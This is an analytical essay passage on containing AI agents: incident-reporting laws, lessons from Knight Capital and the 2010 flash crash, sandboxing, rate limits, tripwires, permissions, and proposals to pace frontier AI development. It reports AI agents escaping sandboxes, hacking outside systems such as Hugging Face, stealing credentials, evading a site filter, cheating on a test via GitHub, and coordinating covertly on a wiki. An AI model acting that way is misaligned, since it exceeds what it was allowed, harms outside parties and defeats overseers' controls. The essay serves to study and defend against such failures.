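It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

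In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to build in kill switches, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has no such requirement (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). A kill switch is a form of manual shutdown, so someone still has to recognize the problem before using it. OpenAI was able to stop its evaluation in July 2026 but didn't do so until 19 July because nobody had recognized the attack. A well-rehearsed switch might have shortened the five and a half hours between the alert and the start of the shutdown.

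### Legal duties to report incidents

The table gives the deadlines for reporting an incident to the authorities.

| Provision | Deadline for the report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days, 10 days after a death, or 2 days for the most disruptive incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
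| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The European deadlines in the first row come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. They are upper limits, since a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. The two-day limit covers widespread infringements of EU law and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* confirms that the duty to report took effect on 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it's unclear how many systems the duty covers before December 2027.

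act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the code as requiring a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

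California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send it their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The internal-use requirement matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests rather than in products.

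New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts the act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15-day deadline. The insurance publisher IRMI says a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

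### Reporting helps with the next incident

All these deadlines limit how long a company may take to report an incident it knows about, but not how long it may take to notice one. Article 73's upper limits run from when the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. In the version of New York's law that the governor first signed, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025).

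If all these deadlines had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, starting with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the 24-hour report would have been due on 20 July, the 72-hour report on 22 July and the 15-day report on 3 August. The attack had already ended on 13 July. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip. Even if the tip had been serious enough to fall under one of these laws, a deadline could have shortened only the nine days after Anthropic noticed it.

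Under Article 73, a market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report. Up to 22 days can therefore pass between the company's discovery and the authority's response, or nine days in the most urgent cases.

That pace makes sense for a faulty product. If a medical AI system misreads scans in hundreds of hospitals, a response after three weeks still protects later patients. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of reporting. Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in ways that could obscure the cause, unless it informs the authorities first.

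In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI had made the Hugging Face attack public, which shows how much one company's disclosure can help others. Unlike OpenAI's public statement, official reports don't necessarily reach other developers. SB 53, as published on CounselStack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Secrecy may make companies more willing to report embarrassing details, but other developers then depend on the state to warn them.

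### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software became too fast for people to follow long before AI agents did, and financial regulators have examined its failures in detail. One of the clearest cases is Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure as part of a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

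Over several days in late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had activated the old code, so when a new trading program began on 1 August, orders meant for the new software activated the old code on that server.

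The old code had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server now kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

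From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled," which referred to the old code. Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and these trades began. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large volume of shares building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring tool didn't display that limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to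 run the old code too.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so software that halted the router when the account passed its $2 million limit would have stopped it within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but none for the router.

An SEC rule that took effect in July 2011 required brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders. Knight's staff carried out the legally required review of the company's systems and wrongly concluded that they complied. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

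Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market by mistake. It fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether others could send bad orders. OpenAI's response to the compromise of its software server on 5 July 2026 was similarly narrow.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators traced the crash largely to a fund manager's software, which was selling E-Minis, a type of futures contract on the S&P 500 index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the software was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

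High-frequency traders, who use software to trade within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts in the first nine minutes. They then sold aggressively for three minutes. Their selling increased the trading volume, which made the fund manager's software sell faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded contracts with each other because there were too few other buyers.

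At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared, and the price of E-Minis began to recover. A large fund that tracks the same index recovered next.

Nobody could have worked out what was wrong in five seconds, but the pause didn't depend on that, because the exchange had decided beforehand what kind of price movement should trigger it. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders and led to the rally. The company has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and a single crash can't show what prices would have done without the pause. But the recovery began right after it, and the explanation is plausible because a pause interrupts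 a loop in which selling causes more selling.

The pause didn't stop the software behind the selling, which kept going until 2:51, more than five minutes later, by which time prices were rising. The pause also didn't apply to individual shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time, because an automatic stop protects only the places where someone thought to install it. The SEC later worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far.

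Five seconds may also be too short after a major news event. An advisory committee raised this concern even though it found that the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Traders can quickly see that a price is absurd when there is no news, but after a major event they need time to judge what the right price is.

### How AI agents differ from trading software

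Stock exchanges can set automatic stops because much of the danger shows up in a few numbers, such as prices and the size of a trader's positions. No comparable number shows that an AI agent is stealing passwords. A developer can count the agent's network connections or failed logins, but these counts may also be high in a legitimate hacking test.

An exchange can also pause every trader in a product at once, because all their orders pass through its computers. AI agents act across the internet, where nobody has that power. Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its own systems but couldn't pause the agents themselves.

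When an exchange pauses trading, thousands of traders are ready to buy if the price is too low. An AI agent has no comparable group ready to correct it. If an agent is about to publish stolen data, a five-second pause won't help unless a person or a program cancels the action in that time.

Unlike Knight's trading router, AI agents often look for a way around whatever blocks them, so an automatic stop for agents has to withstand attempts to get past it.

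Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices. After the flash crash, CME Group argued for uniform rules on when to do this. Cancelled trades and financial losses can hurt the people involved, but money can rarely compensate as fully for stolen personal data.

The comparison holds best when an agent causes harm by repeating an action too often. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by continuing to act on it, for example by repeatedly trying to repair a faulty service. A limit on restarts would contain this kind of error much as a position limit would have contained Knight's.

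### Limits and tripwires for agents

A spending limit stops an agent once it has used a set amount of money or computing power, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given time. A tripwire is something that no legitimate task should touch, such as a fake password left in a file. Any attempt to use the password locks the agent out. Blocking monitors can also stop an agent while everyone is asleep, but they have to recognize each harmful action as harmful.

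These safeguards work only against patterns that someone foresaw. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent that steals data cheaply. If Hugging Face had automatically suspended any account after ten blocked attempts to reach its credential stores, it could have locked out some of the agents without waiting for a person. But the agents might have spread their attempts over several accounts or looked elsewhere.

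A developer that runs thousands of agents also needs a limit on their combined activity, and it has to know which agents to count together. With a cap of 100 outside requests per agent, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack could still have made 70,000 requests, about four times the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered. Knight similarly had limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the firm as a whole.

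A low limit will interrupt legitimate work and tempt people to raise it or turn it off, while a high one allows an agent to do a lot of damage before reaching it. Knight's example suggests starting with limits that already exist on paper. The company had set the $2 million limit itself but had never connected it to anything that could stop the router.

### Isolation

Isolation should work without anyone watching, since an agent can't attack an outside system it can't reach. Developers relied heavily on it in their hacking tests, but in 2026 it failed at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

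TechTarget lists two further cases from August. Meta said its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into another company's systems. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to search GitHub for the answers to its test. The second case did little harm, but a model could have used the same connection to attack someone.

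A gap in a sandbox is especially dangerous when many agents run inside it. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a certain gap, the chance that at least one finds it is 63 percent with 10,000 agents working independently and 95 percent with 30,000. OpenAI's tests in July ran on that scale, and some of the agents could also share what they found.

Anthropic acknowledges it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to let the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic's own computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

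A second layer helps most if it doesn't share the first layer's weaknesses. If each layer has a gap in 1 out of 20 setups and the gaps are unrelated, only 1 setup out of 400 has a gap in both. But two sandboxes that depend on the same software server may fail together.

After the incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find various faulty settings that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Faulty settings are therefore probably more common than the publicized incidents suggest.

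A working sandbox prevents harm whether or not anyone is monitoring the agent, and developers can test it before the agent starts. Verma objects that people can't contain what they can't see. This is true after the sandbox fails, when staff can learn from monitoring that it no longer works.

### Permissions, delays and backups

An agent with minimal permissions has only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that summarizes customer complaints may need to read a database but has no reason to delete anything from it. Limiting access this way reduces the damage an agent can do if it misbehaves, even if nobody notices. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to its customers' data or to the files that contain its models.

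Permissions fail when someone grants too many or when the agent obtains someone else's. Both happened at Hugging Face. Broad permissions are also convenient because an agent with narrow ones stops to ask for more, which adds to the requests people approve out of habit.

An enforced delay postpones an action's effect. For example, a company might hide all deleted data for 24 hours before erasing it. The delay is automatic, but it prevents harm only if someone cancels the deletion before the data is erased.

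Delaying when an action becomes permanent can give people time to stop it. A team that needs an hour to respond can't prevent a deletion that becomes permanent after ten seconds. If the delay is 24 hours, the same team can prevent every harmful deletion that its monitor flags in time.

Delays work for actions that can wait, such as deletions, large payments or the publication of new software. Even a few minutes' delay might have helped when Mythos 5 published a malicious package, if the registry had scanned the package before anyone could install it. For an agent that handles emergency calls, a delay could do more harm than the errors it prevents. A long delay on every routine action would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

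Backups give people more time to notice a problem, but they usually expire. If a company keeps them for 30 days and nobody notices for twelve weeks that an agent has altered some records, the last correct copy will be gone. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to delete the backups, so at least one copy has to be out of its reach. Backups also can't undo a leak, because restoring the original data doesn't remove the copies.

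### Training and not running the system

A model that doesn't try to break into other companies is safer than one that tries and fails. Anthropic found that special training environments for alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking, which it suspects contributed to its models' break-ins. Such training applies in every run, including unmonitored ones.

However, training makes harmful actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. In Anthropic's simulated hacking test, even the two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs. If a developer accidentally created such a situation and ran it ten times, a model with that rate would have a 97 percent chance of taking a severely harmful action at least once. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance would be about 1 percent over ten runs, but at least one such action would be almost certain over 10,000 runs.

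Training can go wrong without anyone noticing, and the faults then affect every copy of the model. Training is therefore a poor substitute for isolation or narrow permissions, which still limit the damage when training has failed.

Leaving a system switched off is the only safeguard that no agent can get around, provided the developer knows what is running. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model when it shut down the others in July 2026. A developer that leaves a system off also gives up its benefits and can't stop a competitor from running a similar one.

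## Would slowing development make correction feasible?

Because competitors could carry on if one developer slowed down alone, most proposals to slow AI involve several companies or countries. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

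They want the option to slow down, but aren't asking anyone to do so yet. Their reason is that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They also think competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's page later showed 1,171, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 in early August. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Some leaders of several laboratories therefore share the worry, though the count doesn't show what proportion of their employees agree.

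Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field. A company paces itself when it puts safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflict, as Anthropic did when it froze its training environments in April. Pacing across the field requires companies and governments to coordinate in a way that others can verify.

Coordinating a slowdown is hard because each laboratory gains by continuing while the others slow down and loses by slowing down alone. All of them may therefore race even if all would prefer a slower pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. An agreement solves this problem only if each laboratory can check that the others are complying.

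### Answers from companies and governments

OpenAI supported the letter cautiously. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a company statement that AI may accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg objected on the day the letter appeared. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), he argued that preaching AI doom and centralizing control is the greater danger. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed two weeks earlier a US-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

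In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to the essay.

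In a statement of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and holds the view that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive.

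The White House chose self-regulation instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

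The dispute also involves China. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their September talks. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) welcomes this. A hotline could help one country learn from the other's accidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either develops AI.

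### Fourteen days

The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

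The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to 50 km/h, which he already considered dangerous because the driver needs to stop. He now thinks the offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h.

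A rough calculation supports his complaint about the size of the offer. OpenAI released its last two flagship models almost eleven weeks apart. If a company on that schedule stopped all work on the next model during each wait, a 14-day wait would slow it by about 15 percent, and waits of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 44 to 54 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models.

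Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to gain. Anthropic's first step is therefore much too small to meet his goal unless other measures supply most of the delay.

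Anthropic postponed pre-training for its next model, the first major stage of building it, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

### The case for slowing down

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when a group outside the leading laboratories first called for one. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have had little to study. Researchers can reproduce and investigate the ways today's models misbehave, so they could make use of the extra time.

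Anthropic's latest delay suggests how developers might use the extra time. The company moved more people to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It did not say how serious the issues were, which makes the number less informative. OpenAI deployed its improved monitor only after the July attack.

More time also lets developers take precautions based on each other's accidents. The UK AI Security Institute's own agents made their first attacks only four days after OpenAI's disclosure, which left very little time to redesign a test. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that new models will arrive every couple of weeks, each making the consequences of misalignment greater, and that efforts to reduce the risk may not keep up.

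However, slowing development wouldn't require anyone to spend the extra time on safety. Anthropic's April incidents went unnoticed until July because nobody had searched for them, and a slower release schedule alone wouldn't have changed that.

### Would care be enough?

Someone who agrees with the security experts that ordinary failings caused the Hugging Face attack could conclude that companies need better security however fast they develop AI. The best evidence for this view is that some of the missed precautions, such as removing OpenAI's shared server, would have been easy to take.

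More time also wouldn't have helped with a warning that managers chose to ignore. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

But Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to security and partly to two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Closing an internet connection contains a model with these faults but doesn't correct it, and nobody yet knows how to remove them reliably.

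Taking more care will often also slow a company's work. Anthropic moved engineers off new features in the spring because its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The security argument is therefore weak against pacing within a company, though it is strong against the claim that the whole field had to slow down to prevent the July attacks.

### Rivals, defenders and faults that appear in use

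The hardest objection to answer is that some developers wouldn't wait. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader and doesn't slow down. With six waits of 14 days, the leader would lose less than half of its lead. Six waits of 90 days would put it about a year behind, and the rival would have the most capable models. Amodei accepts this concern and calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

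Open-weight models make enforcement harder still because anyone can download their files. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw it the way it could withdraw one that runs on its own computers. A few days before the pacing letter, supporters of open models published their own letter, which defends building on existing technology as a source of innovation. Anthropic didn't sign it, though it says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Any pacing agreement would have to settle whether it covers these models.

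Defenders need strong models too, as Hugging Face did in July, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. This is a good reason not to withhold new models from people who protect computer systems. It is a weaker objection to Anthropic's waiting period, which restricts only research on making models more capable, not defensive work.

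Some faults also appear only when agents are used in the real world. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) mention in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that OpenAI's agents hit a UN data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, working around a filter meant to block them. A developer might never have thought to include that site and its filter in a test. But if the next model were delayed, the current one would stay in use, so people would keep finding its faults and have longer to fix them before a successor arrived.

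People who want slower AI development disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want to leave the response to Amodei, who heads the leading company, Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. A limit on development could protect its lead, whether or not it intends this. Outside evaluators and a law would reduce the problem, since the company wouldn't be the only judge of its own restraint.

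### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows its harms well enough to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore advised choosing options that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be mistaken.

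Amodei's view of 2023 fits the early half of this dilemma, because a pause then would have come before researchers knew what to look for. There are also signs of the later half. Torreggiani and colleagues cite an estimate that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population uses AI. Investors have also paid for growth that a slowdown would delay. Torreggiani and colleagues give the steam boiler as a historical example. Industrialists argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, and deadly explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

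Releasing a model gradually can reveal its harms before many people depend on it. But staged releases tend to miss rare faults, and they don't prevent harm that happens before release, as it did at Hugging Face. A developer can also run internal tests in stages, starting with ten agents, reading what they do, and then moving to a hundred. However, ten agents may never form the kind of group that more than a thousand formed in July. Working in stages therefore makes the dilemma less severe without removing it, and it depends on people being willing to stop between stages when something looks wrong.

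### Which delays would help?

Slowing development can give developers time to improve monitoring, response and sandboxing before they have to protect against a more capable agent, but it doesn't slow an agent that is already running.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor catches 60 percent of a new model's harmful actions at first, and 90 percent after engineers have spent six weeks adapting it. If a new model replaces the old one every four weeks, the monitor stays at 60 percent. It averages about 74 percent with eleven weeks between models, and about 82 percent with 22 weeks. Lengthening the interval from four weeks to eleven therefore helps more than lengthening it from eleven to 22.

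The table compares possible waiting periods with how long some of the work took in 2026.

| Work | Time it took | Done within 14 days? | Within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops its agents after they get online | Almost 12 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic repairs its training environments | About a month | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic reassesses the incidents it found in July | 6½ weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
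| Anthropic notices the false police tip | 72 days | No | No | Yes |
| METR assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 11 weeks | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic notices its earliest April incidents | At least 12 weeks | No | No | Perhaps |
| Anthropic notices the January break-in | About 7 months | No | No | No |

A fourteen-day wait would have covered only the emergency. The longer waits Amodei recommends would have covered most of the repairs and reviews. Even these would not have prevented harm from the model already running, because Anthropic's rule restricts only one use of a new model.

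### Limiting groups of agents

A narrower approach is to restrict the most dangerous ways of running agents and let development continue. In September 2026, Davenport proposed limits on large groups of agents. Such a limit acts on the system while it is running, which a slower release schedule does not. In the earlier sandbox example, the chance that any agent finds the gap would fall from 63 to 1 percent if the group were reduced from 10,000 agents to 100.

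The gain disappears if a developer runs a hundred such groups in the same sandbox. A cap on the intended size of a group would also not have helped in July, when agents that OpenAI meant to work alone formed a group. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. An effective rule would have to limit how many agents can share a server or reach the same website, so it would largely be a rule about isolation.

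Developers could apply such a limit to hacking tests with little disruption. It would greatly hinder research, because the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents. Even with a limit, having people read the agents' output would be impractical. At the rate those agents wrote, following just 100 of them would take about 740 people at once.

### How much time is left?

How urgent this is depends on when AI becomes much more dangerous, and experts' estimates differ by decades. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presents this as a worry and gives no probability.

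The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil said he expected a longer wait. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute had polled specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

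| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Badly behaved agents might be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Runaway progress produces AI better than any human expert | 20 percent chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
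| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if it happens this century) |
| Experts in the same survey | The same | 2050 (median, if it happens this century) |

The rows describe different events, so part of the disagreement is only apparent. For example, an AI could take over computers without being able to outperform lawyers and accountants. The survey also predates the July attacks and most of the year's results in mathematics, so its participants might give earlier dates now.

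Preparation can still be useful if full automation comes late. Erdil's median date for it is more than a decade away, but Erdil also sees a 20 percent chance of runaway progress within about two years. If the later dates are right, little effort would be wasted by designing ways to verify a slowdown, as the signatories of the July letter want. A long slowdown now would be much harder to justify on those dates, because it would delay the medical and economic benefits that Amodei expects from AI.

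If Amodei's worry is justified, governments may be too slow. A developer that releases a flagship model every eleven weeks would release only two to four more in the 6 to 12 months he gave. Twelve months would end in September 2027, three months before the European Union's duty of human oversight begins to apply to most high-risk systems.
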